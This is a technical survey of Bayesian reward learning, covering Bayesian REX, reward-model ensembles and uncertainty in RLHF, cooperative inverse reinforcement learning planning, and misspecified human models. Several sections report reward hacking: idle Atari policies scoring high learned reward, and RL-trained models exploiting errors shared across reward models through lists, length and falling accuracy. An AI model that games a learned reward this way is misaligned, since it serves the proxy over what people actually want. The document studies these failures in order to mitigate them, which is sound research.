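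Players trained on the learned rewards beat the best recording in all five games. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 and the trained player averaged about 390. T-REX, an earlier method that learns a point estimate from the same rankings, reached 221 in Breakout and did worse than Bayesian REX in three of the five games.

Comparisons are sometimes worse evidence than demonstrations. The researchers tested both methods on small grids, where ordinary Bayesian IRL is feasible. Given 20 ranked random walks, Bayesian REX's policies fell short of the best possible return by 0.006. Bayesian IRL's fell short by 3.078, because Bayesian IRL treated the random walks as purposeful. Given 20 optimal demonstrations, however, Bayesian IRL fell short by only 0.009, while Bayesian REX, which could compare them only with random play, fell short by 0.034.

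The posterior also gave some protection against reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what the person wanted. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that never acts survives until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps, with a score of zero. Its predicted return, averaged over the posterior, was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a player that scored about 2,600. A point estimate equal to the posterior mean would therefore have favoured doing nothing. The 5th percentile of the posterior reversed the ranking, with a return of −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the player.

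The same check failed in Seaquest, where the idle policy's 5th percentile was 842, compared with about 25 for a competent player. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of idle play and sampled again, the idle policy's 5th percentile dropped to −578.

### What the frozen features leave out

Bayesian REX's posterior covers 64 weights and treats the network that computes the features as fixed. If two behaviours produce the same feature totals, every sampled reward values them equally, so the posterior shows no uncertainty about which one the person would prefer. Leaving the ranking task out of the feature training cut the Beam Rider score from over 5,500 to under 200 and the Enduro score to zero, but the error bars don't include this variation. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds hold only if the feature training was good, and they leave detecting missing features to future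 work.

They also tried an ensemble of five networks, trained separately on the same task, each of which learned its own features. Averaged over its members, the ensemble ranked the idle policy last in every game, including Seaquest. But in Breakout and Seaquest it ranked competent players below a barely trained one.

Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, although Bayesian REX had sampled a posterior for Atari games six years earlier. The claim holds in the narrow sense that QVIRL needs only demonstrations and trains its image network together with the posterior, while Bayesian REX needs rankings and fixes its network before inference begins.

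### Too many weights for a posterior

Reward models for language models also use the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but the comparisons are between two answers to a prompt instead of two game recordings. Computing a posterior over all of a reward model's weights is infeasible. With 46,000 comparisons, a typical number in research experiments, scoring one MCMC proposal would take 92,000 runs of the network. A Gaussian approximation avoids sampling but needs a covariance for every pair of weights, and storing these for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 100 million terabytes.

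Researchers therefore train a handful of models or keep a posterior over a small part of one. The Laplace approximation is a common way to get such a posterior. It fits a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights, narrow in directions where a small change would make the training data much less likely and wide elsewhere. When applied to the last layer alone, the method gives the reward of an answer with features z a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H measures how sensitive the fit is to changes in that layer's weights. This uncertainty is large when z differs from anything the comparisons tested. Bayesian REX also keeps a posterior over only the last layer, but it samples with MCMC instead of using a formula. Both methods ignore uncertainty about the features.

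Low-rank adapters make it possible to extend the posterior to deeper layers. They are small matrices added to a frozen network, and fine-tuning changes only them. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the adapters had about 6 million weights, while an earlier approach had to handle a billion. The covariance still has an entry for each of the 18 trillion pairs of weights, so it needs further approximation. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied the technique to reward models.

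| Method | Uncertainty it captures | Extra memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K separate reward models | Dependence on random seeds, and on pretraining if that differs | K − 1 more models | K training runs, K passes per answer |
| K small heads on one model | Fit of the heads, with shared features | K small heads | Little beyond one pass |
| K low-rank adapters | Fit of the adapters, which can change features in every layer | K sets of adapters | K training runs, K passes per answer |
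| Laplace, last layer | Last-layer weights, with fixed features | One d × d matrix for d features | One pass and about d² operations |
| Laplace, adapters | Adapter weights close to one solution | Approximate covariance of millions of weights | A forward and a backward pass |
| Variance or quantile head | Spread in the ratings themselves | A few extra outputs | One pass |

Ensembles that take less compute sometimes do as well as those that take more. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one shared model performed about as well as three complete reward models, and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

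### The 2023 ensemble experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) avoided the expense of human raters by having a reward model with 7 billion parameters label pairs of answers. They used the labels to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Because human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels wrong.

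They compared three rules for combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose four members give one answer 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give a second answer 1.5. The first answer wins under the mean, by 2 to 1.5, but loses under the lowest score, by −2 to 1.5. It also loses under the third rule with λ = 0.5, because its variance of 4 reduces its score to 0, while the second answer has no variance and stays at 1.5.

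The first test was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the stand-in's score for the chosen answers by about 30% over single reward models when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, choosing by the ensemble's mean still produced lower stand-in scores as n grew, while the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem but stopped it only with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

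Hahami and colleagues later showed that all three rules come from one formula, −c log E[exp(−r/c)], where r is the uncertain reward and c sets how cautious the score is. A very large c gives the mean, a c close to zero gives the lowest score, and a Gaussian r gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2c. They also calculated that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. The variance rule can also score an answer lower than any member did. With λ = 2, the disputed answer above would get −6.

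Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the unusual answers that optimization produces. The scores differed more between models from different pretraining runs than between models from the same run.

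For summaries of Reddit posts, they used best-of-n sampling and had a larger reward model compare the selected summaries with the original model's. With single 3-billion-parameter reward models, the selected summaries won 85.3% of the time. Ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles that also differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. The last kind takes the most compute to build, because every member needs its own pretraining run.

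Even in these ensembles, the members shared errors. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty on disagreement would have done little to prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same direction far from the training data.

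Suppose each ensemble member's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. A single model then has an error variance of 2, an average of five has 1.2, and an average of a thousand still has 1.001. Disagreement among the members reflects only the independent part, so it can't be used to detect the shared error, which averaging doesn't reduce.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

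Recent work has reduced the computation needed for uncertainty estimates and better explained when they help, but errors shared across reward models remain the main weakness. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the learned reward is close enough to the true reward on average, gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. It also derives how fast averaging several reward models closes the gap between the two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes harmless shared errors, such as overrating all answers to a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change which answer is best, from harmful ones. For example, if every model overrates long answers, averaging preserves the error and optimization can exploit it.

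Using models from different developers does not necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average verdict of four evaluators: the model itself and three others, from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment used a plain average, so it doesn't show whether a disagreement penalty would have delayed the fall in accuracy.

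In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider ensembles too computationally demanding to run during reinforcement learning. They instead train one reward model to output quantiles of the likely rating and use held-out data to adjust the width of its intervals. Answers with wide intervals then count for less in training. In their example, a reward model gives 20 to a padded answer that ignores a request for brevity and 8 to a good short one. The group of four answers averages 9, so a standard method would reinforce the padded answer and discourage the good one. Pan and colleagues report better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Their guarantee that the intervals cover the true rating depends on new answers resembling the held-out data, which becomes a less safe assumption as training changes the answers.

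*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods on the same data: small heads, adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score varies. No method was best in every setting, and the model's size and starting point affected the results most. Methods that work on top of a frozen model did much better when that model had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, as expected if a last-layer posterior is only as good as its features. The study tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required. It measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates but did not test whether better estimates reduce reward hacking.

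One result suggests that caution at an earlier stage can backfire. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on preference data with three strengths of penalty for departing from its original behaviour, then optimized it against the average of three reward models. Their measure of hacking damage rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. Three settings are weak evidence, since they would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

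### A cautious policy without a belief about its user

A disagreement penalty uses uncertainty about reward during training, but the trained assistant doesn't necessarily represent that uncertainty. During reinforcement learning, the reward models score each answer, and the policy learns to avoid answers on which they disagree. Developers then deploy the policy, usually without the reward models. The policy may still infer what its user wants from the conversation, as language models often can, but the penalty doesn't require it to hold probabilities over the user's goals or to revise them. Best-of-n sampling keeps the reward models running after deployment, but they score answers the same way for every user and don't update on an individual user's choices.

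The disagreement penalty also doesn't reward questions for the information they bring. In the packing example, the assistant asked first because the reply could change what it fetched. The penalty would lower the score for fetching the skis without raising the score for asking. The policy would tend towards whatever the reward models agree on, whether or not that was a question.

Hahami and colleagues derive their cautious formula by imagining an adversary who picks an unfavourable reward but is penalized for straying from the evidence. Their Bayesian derivation, which treats higher reward as exponentially stronger evidence that an answer is optimal, reverses the signs and raises the scores of uncertain answers, so the caution does not follow from Bayes' rule. Pessimism is a defence against a faulty reward model, chosen because optimization exploits the model's errors.

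*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to an updating belief, with a reward model that infers a posterior from a few examples at the time of use. But the posterior belongs to the scorer, and the policy that writes the answers doesn't plan with it. (Some newer assistants do track one user's goals, in words.)

Standard RLHF fits a single reward to many raters, so even a perfect posterior over that reward would miss uncertainty about what a particular user wants. Suppose that raters choose a long answer over a short one 70% of the time. Everyone might lean slightly towards long answers, or 70% of people might always want long answers and 30% always want short ones. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap to both populations, ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 with β = 1. With enough data, every member of an ensemble converges to that gap and they stop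 disagreeing. Yet in the divided population, the assistant still doesn't know which kind of person it is talking to, though it could find out by asking one question.

Conversely, on an obscure topic with only three comparisons, the raters may agree completely while the reward models disagree, because the models have so little to learn from. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more ratings would remove it. They call the spread that remains however many ratings are collected aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. For an assistant with one user, much of that "noise" is uncertainty that the user could resolve.

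A variance or quantile head can capture the spread between raters if the data preserve it. Comparison labels often don't, because a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same label, as Hahami and colleagues point out. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures uncertainty from ignorance by disagreement within an ensemble and uncertainty from noise by variation between annotators, then discounts rewards for both. The method cut reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine alternatives, but it was tested in simple decision problems and simulated robot control, not in language models.

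Discounting is questionable when people want different things. The spread between raters would be a natural prior P(θ) for a new user, which the assistant could then update. If training penalizes the spread instead, the policy learns to avoid answers that divide people, including those the new user would have liked best.

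## Planning under a belief: the cooking game and its exact solution

An assistant with an accurate belief about what a person wants still has to decide what to do. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with a small cooking game. A person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) and can't tell the assistant which. On each turn, the person and the assistant each add one unit of an ingredient or wait. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish the person wants, and 0 otherwise.

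Suppose the game lasts two turns and the assistant thinks the recipes are equally likely. Together the players can add four units, and soup needs all four. If the assistant waits to see what the person does, soup becomes impossible. If it adds tomatoes, it spoils the sandwich. Adding meat keeps both recipes possible. With a third turn, the assistant could wait for the person's first move and still have time to help make soup. Its belief is the same in both games, but the best action also depends on what it will learn from the person's next move and whether there will be time to use it.

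The assistant therefore needs a conditional plan, which gives an action to take now and a further plan for each thing the person might do next. One such plan is to add meat, then add bread if the person added bread, or tomatoes if the person added tomatoes. A planner calculates the reward each plan would get under each recipe and weights these rewards by the belief, as in the packing example.

### How hard the general problem is

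When an agent can see the whole state of the world, algorithms can find its best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Hiding part of the state makes planning much harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that solving a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. They also showed that an agent probably can't follow an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited precomputation.

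Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that if the interaction has no fixed end, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given level of reward. This is less of an obstacle when later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away has 0.6% of its original weight, so a planner can stop at a finite horizon and bound its error. The undecidability results for approximate solutions apply only to problems without discounting.

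Adding a second decision-maker makes planning harder still. In a decentralized POMDP, several agents share a reward but make different observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with two agents. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and solving it probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Each agent must choose a response to everything it might observe without knowing what the other has observed. An assistance game is a decentralized POMDP because only the person sees θ.

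Assistance problems do have helpful structure, since the goal stays fixed and the assistant can see everything except the goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues investigated whether this makes planning easier in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). They treated the user as part of the environment, with a fixed rule for acting on a hidden goal, and found that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect.

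Fern and colleagues' proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The user's goal is one clause of a formula, and the user and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false. The user sets variables at random, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones.

These results make it very unlikely that any efficient method is exact for every assistance problem. They don't show that a particular kitchen is hard to plan for, or that a simple approximation would do badly there. Fern and colleagues also studied a setting in which the assistant offers help before each of the user's actions, the user always accepts useful help, and a wrong offer does no harm. Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete, but a short-sighted rule guarantees a low limit on wrong offers.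 The assistant offers whatever suits the largest share of the goals that remain possible, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each wrong offer eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so if the user wants one of 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most ten wrong offers before it knows which one. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the cooking game, where adding tomatoes to a sandwich does harm.

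### The 2016 reduction

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game is easier to solve than a general decentralized POMDP because the only private information is θ, which the person learns at the start. Both players see the same world and each other's actions.

A hypothetical coordinator sees everything the two players both see, but not θ. On each turn, it gives the assistant an action and gives the person a table that lists one action for each possible θ. The person looks up the true θ and takes the action beside it. The coordinator is a single agent with part of the state hidden, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. This POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameters.

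The difficulty now lies in the number of actions. The table has |Θ| rows, and the coordinator can fill each row in |Aᴴ| ways, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible tables. Together with the assistant's own action, this gives

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| joint actions.

With three ingredients and the option to wait, each player has four actions. There are 4² × 4 = 64 joint actions with two recipes and 4¹⁰ × 4 = 4,194,304 with ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem could still be very challenging because of the larger action space.

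### The modified Bellman update

Most of these tables are useless. For example, one tells a person who wants a sandwich to add tomatoes and a person who wants soup to wait. Malik and colleagues avoided listing the tables by using the fact that the person knows θ. Given a candidate plan for the assistant, the planner can work out how a rational person would respond.

Value iteration, the standard exact method, starts at the last turn and works backwards. By the time it considers an earlier turn, it knows what every continuation is worth under every θ. The modified update then proceeds as follows:

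1. Take a candidate plan, which consists of an action aᴿ and a continuation v(aᴴ) for each action the person might take.
2. For each θ and each aᴴ, calculate the expected value of the continuation that would follow.
3. For each θ, keep the highest of these values, discount it and add the immediate reward.

In symbols, if α(s, θ) is the value of a plan in world state s when the person wants θ, then

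α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α′(s′, θ),

where the maximum is over the person's actions aᴴ, the sum is over next states s′, and α′ is the value of the continuation v(aᴴ).

This preserves optimality because the rows of the table don't interact. Under a belief b, the value of a table is the sum over θ of b(θ) times the value of the action in θ's row. Changing the action for soup affects only the soup term, since the plan already fixes how the assistant will respond to each action. The best table therefore has the best action in every row. For ten recipes, the planner compares four actions in each of ten rows, or 40 values, instead of about a million tables. It still considers all of the assistant's options, but it now branches on only |Aᴿ| actions, which is four regardless of the number of recipes.

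The 2016 reduction assumes a perfectly rational person. The modified update can relax this assumption by replacing the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by the probability that the person takes each one. These probabilities can come from any model based on the person's Q-values, including Boltzmann rationality. The Q-values account for the assistant's future responses, so the simulated person can still teach the assistant.

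However, the proof of optimality relies on the person choosing the action with the highest value, and the guarantee weakens when the person makes mistakes. Suppose β = 2 and the person's two actions are worth 2 and 0. A Boltzmann-rational person then earns 1.96 on average. If the assistant responds better to the worse action, raising that action's value to 1, the person chooses it more often and the average falls to 1.88. Value iteration discards any continuation that is never better than the alternatives, so it can discard one that would have discouraged mistakes.

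### Speed-ups and remaining limits

Malik and colleagues first timed the two updates on games with two ingredients, which give each player three actions.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified update was about 60 times faster with two recipes and about 3,500 times faster with three. The number of joint actions fell only 9-fold and 27-fold, but the savings multiply over turns because the planner builds longer plans from the ones it keeps. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, because each ingredient gives both players another action. With three ingredients, the standard update hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

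For larger games, the researchers built the same idea into approximate planners. Point-based value iteration plans for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. With five ingredients and an hour to run, the standard version found a plan with a value of zero. The modified version reached the maximum possible value with five, six and seven ingredients. POMCP, another planner, estimates values by simulating many random games. Its modified version was the only one of three methods to solve the games with six and seven ingredients in 30,000 simulations. One of the solved cooking games had about 10 billion states. In a second domain, a person and a Mars rover took turns steering the rover to rocks on a 5×5 grid. The modified POMCP solved a version with two-step turns within two hours, while the other methods ran out of memory.

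With the modified update, the number of joint actions no longer grows exponentially as rewards are added, but the number of conditional plans still grows very quickly as the game gets longer. With four actions for each player, the assistant has 4⁵ = 1,024 two-turn plans and 4²¹, or about 4 trillion, three-turn plans before the planner discards any. When Malik and colleagues tested their assistant with people, they kept the game to two turns because they could solve longer games only approximately.

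The number of world states also grows exponentially with the number of ingredients. Even Θ can be exponentially large if θ combines many separate preferences, and every plan needs a value for each θ. (A later assistant for building in Minecraft used learned planning instead of an exact solution.)

### Teaching the assistant

The exact solutions also show how the person should behave. Ordinary IRL assumes the person acts as if alone. In the cooking game, such a person would pick the first ingredient at random, from all three ingredients for soup or from meat and bread for a sandwich. If the assistant sees them pick bread, its belief that they want a sandwich rises from 0.5 to only (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

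In the optimal solution, the assistant starts with meat, while the person adds tomatoes if they want soup or waits if they want a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup, and both players can finish the sandwich by adding bread on the second turn. In Malik and colleagues' games with three ingredients, this solution always produced the right recipe, while the one based on IRL failed up to half the time.

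A "pedagogic" person chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, and a "pragmatic" assistant expects the person to do this. A "literal" person acts as if the assistant had nothing to learn, and a "literal" assistant assumes the person is acting that way.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person benefits from teaching the assistant, even though this means first making a choice that is worth slightly less. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the assistant then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the assistant would take this as a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first step and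 gains 4.1 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way, even when the system assumes that they don't.

Teaching works best when both players know what the signals mean. In the two-turn cooking game, the person could also signal a sandwich by adding bread, as long as both players understood that starting with tomatoes meant soup. The game therefore has more than one optimal pair of policies. A planner can choose one pair and program the assistant with its policy, but it can't program the person with the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work.

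Malik and colleagues tested mismatched pairs in simulation, with three ingredients and four recipes. When a rational person taught, even a literal assistant that expected a rational person always made the right recipe. The assistants averaged about 70% success when the person was rational but literal, and about 41% when the person was both literal and noisy. The assistants' expectations mattered less. Averaged over all the simulated people, the two pragmatic assistants succeeded 77% of the time, a literal assistant that expected a rational person 76%, and one that expected a noisy person 66%.

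They also ran a pilot with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. The researchers told the participants which assistant expected to be taught and which would simply observe. The assistants did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the pragmatic one was significantly more successful with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it overall. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both.

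### When people do not teach

A pragmatic assistant can misread someone who isn't teaching. If a person in the cooking game waits because they are distracted, the assistant will conclude that they want a sandwich. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, treating a teacher as literal or treating a literal person as a teacher. They proved that, in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs have a fixed order:

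teacher and pragmatic assistant ≥ teacher and literal assistant ≥ literal person and literal assistant ≥ literal person and pragmatic assistant.

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a teacher. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal assistant is the best partner for a literal person. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher therefore never gives a better result than mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

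Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own path. The other group knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also earn the learner's points.

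From the first group's paths, the pragmatic assistant inferred the reward less accurately than the literal one, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse with the second group, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant had done better in simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the model assumed.

Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach, and the literal model fitted 30% of the group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

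Giving the pragmatic assistant a model that predicted people's actions much better didn't make its inferences more accurate. A model can predict better by getting the frequency of unmistakable actions right, but this doesn't help the assistant, which can already interpret those actions. The same model may be worse at predicting ambiguous actions, where better predictions would help. The experiment was also limited because people finished their demonstrations before any assistant responded, so they couldn't notice and correct misunderstandings.

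### The ceiling on literal reading

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that an assistant that reads people literally can leave them unable to steer it at all. In their block-building game, the person and the assistant each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

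A literal person who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so places the first one at the side half the time. If the assistant's prior for the wide shape is b and it sees a block at the side, its new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the same limit as in the sunglasses example. A prior of 0.2 rises only to 0.33, and any prior below 1/3 stays below one half, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts the first block on top instead, the assistant completes the tall shape by putting its block at the side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a related effect in their 2016 simulations, where teaching worked best when the assistant assumed the person was only moderately reliable.

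Pragmatic reading removes the ceiling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with the literal assistant and let it make occasional mistakes. They then work out how a person who anticipates its responses would act, and build a new assistant that expects this behaviour. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each misplaced one loses 1. With a prior of 0.2 and β = 1 for the literal assistant's choices, the person's first move has the following average values.

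| Person wants | First block at the side | First block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because a block at the side makes the literal assistant more likely to choose wrongly. A block at the side therefore clearly signals the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the pragmatic assistant becomes certain after one move, whatever positive prior it started with. A less reliable person gives a weaker signal. By the same formulas, a block at the side raises the assistant's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71 if the person has β = 5, but only to 0.42 if β = 2, which isn't enough to change what the assistant builds.

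In some games, this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, however long it is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call these games action-separable and prove the result for perfectly rational players under two conditions:

- For every goal, the person's best actions, given how the literal assistant would respond, are not also best for any other goal.
- Signalling has no cost, so each of those actions still allows the pair to earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

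Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions and returns the signals. It avoids planning over beliefs, and its running time grows with |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. However, it requires the values of the game in which the assistant already knows the goal.

The conditions exclude many games. Each goal needs its own action, so four actions can't distinguish ten recipes in one turn. The paperclip example fails the second condition because the person gives up 0.02 to send the signal. The researchers leave games that take several turns of signalling to future work. They tested only the block game, with two shapes, two possible placements and simulated players.

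Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic reading gives people more control even if the assistant's model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, this is true in the sense that a person who knows the signals can get either shape, but the assistant will not necessarily be right more often. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, and the assistant's prior reflects this. The literal assistant always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic assistant is always right with people who teach perfectly, but it is right only 60% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and get the wide one.

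At this prior, more than half of people would have to teach for the pragmatic assistant to be right more often than the literal one. If 5% of people want the wide shape, about nine in ten would have to teach. Once the prior reaches one third, the choice between the two assistants no longer matters in this game, because a block at the side is enough for the literal assistant to build the wide shape too.

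## Inferring rewards with a wrong model of the person

Suppose an assistant has narrowed a person's goal down to two equally likely possibilities. It assumes that each of the person's actions has a 70% chance of pointing to the true goal. But the person has a bias that the assistant's model leaves out, and 60% of their actions point to the wrong goal. Over 30 actions, about 18 favour the wrong goal and 12 favour the right one. Each action changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so 12 on each side cancel out. The other six leave odds of (7/3)⁶, or about 160 to 1, for the wrong goal.

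After another 30 actions like these, the odds are about 26,000 to 1. More data makes the assistant more certain without correcting its error. In the packing example, asking was worthwhile only while the assistant's belief in the likelier trip was below 95%. Here the assistant typically passes that point after about 20 actions, stops asking and fetches the wrong equipment. Better sampling and planning algorithms don't help, because a perfect sampler would reproduce this posterior and a perfect planner would act on it.

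As data accumulate, a Bayesian assistant's belief settles on the reward under which its human model best predicts what the person does. The mismatch is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its predicted probability. In this example, the person chooses the action that favours the wrong goal 60% of the time, while the model predicts 70% under the wrong goal and 30% under the right one. The divergence is therefore 0.02 under the wrong goal and 0.19 under the right one. The difference of 0.17 per action adds up to 5.1 over 30 actions, so on this average the evidence favours the wrong goal by a factor of about 160, whose natural logarithm is 5.1.

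### What a small mismatch can cost

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for a point estimate, the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. With plenty of data, a posterior usually concentrates around the same value, so the results also matter for Bayesian assistants.

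The first theorem is a negative result for problems with continuous actions. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the mismatch between model and person, however small, some possible person stays within that limit in every state and for every reward, and each observed action was that person's most likely choice. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half of the largest error possible.

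In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The assistant sees one choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But this person's θ is near 0, and they hugely overvalue a tiny range of numbers around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it explains the only action the assistant saw.

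The proof places the quirk at exactly the actions in the data. It also relies on those actions being the most likely ones only in the sense that the probability density peaks there. The peak is so narrow that the person would hardly ever choose a number inside it. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

Their positive result assumes that the model is strongly log-concave. This means that as θ varies, the log-probability of each action has a single peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least c. On average over possible datasets,

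‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, and D is the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions in the states that the person visits.

With plenty of data, the estimate θ̃ is the best fit, and θ* fits worse by at most D. Because of log-concavity, the fit drops by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ̃. The squared distance between θ̃ and θ* is therefore at most 2D/c.

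The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so reducing D a hundredfold lowers the limit on the error itself only tenfold. The bound also depends on c, which reflects how strongly the person's actions vary with what they want. If actions depend little on θ, c is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error. Log-concavity can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues give a 3×3 grid on which moving up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so the probability of moving up has two peaks as θ varies.

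A theorem in one paper shows that refining the human model lowers an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. The error can still rise while staying below that bound, so the theorem does not support the paper's conclusion that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Milli and Dragan's model of teaching, for instance, predicted people's actions much better without making the inferred rewards more accurate.

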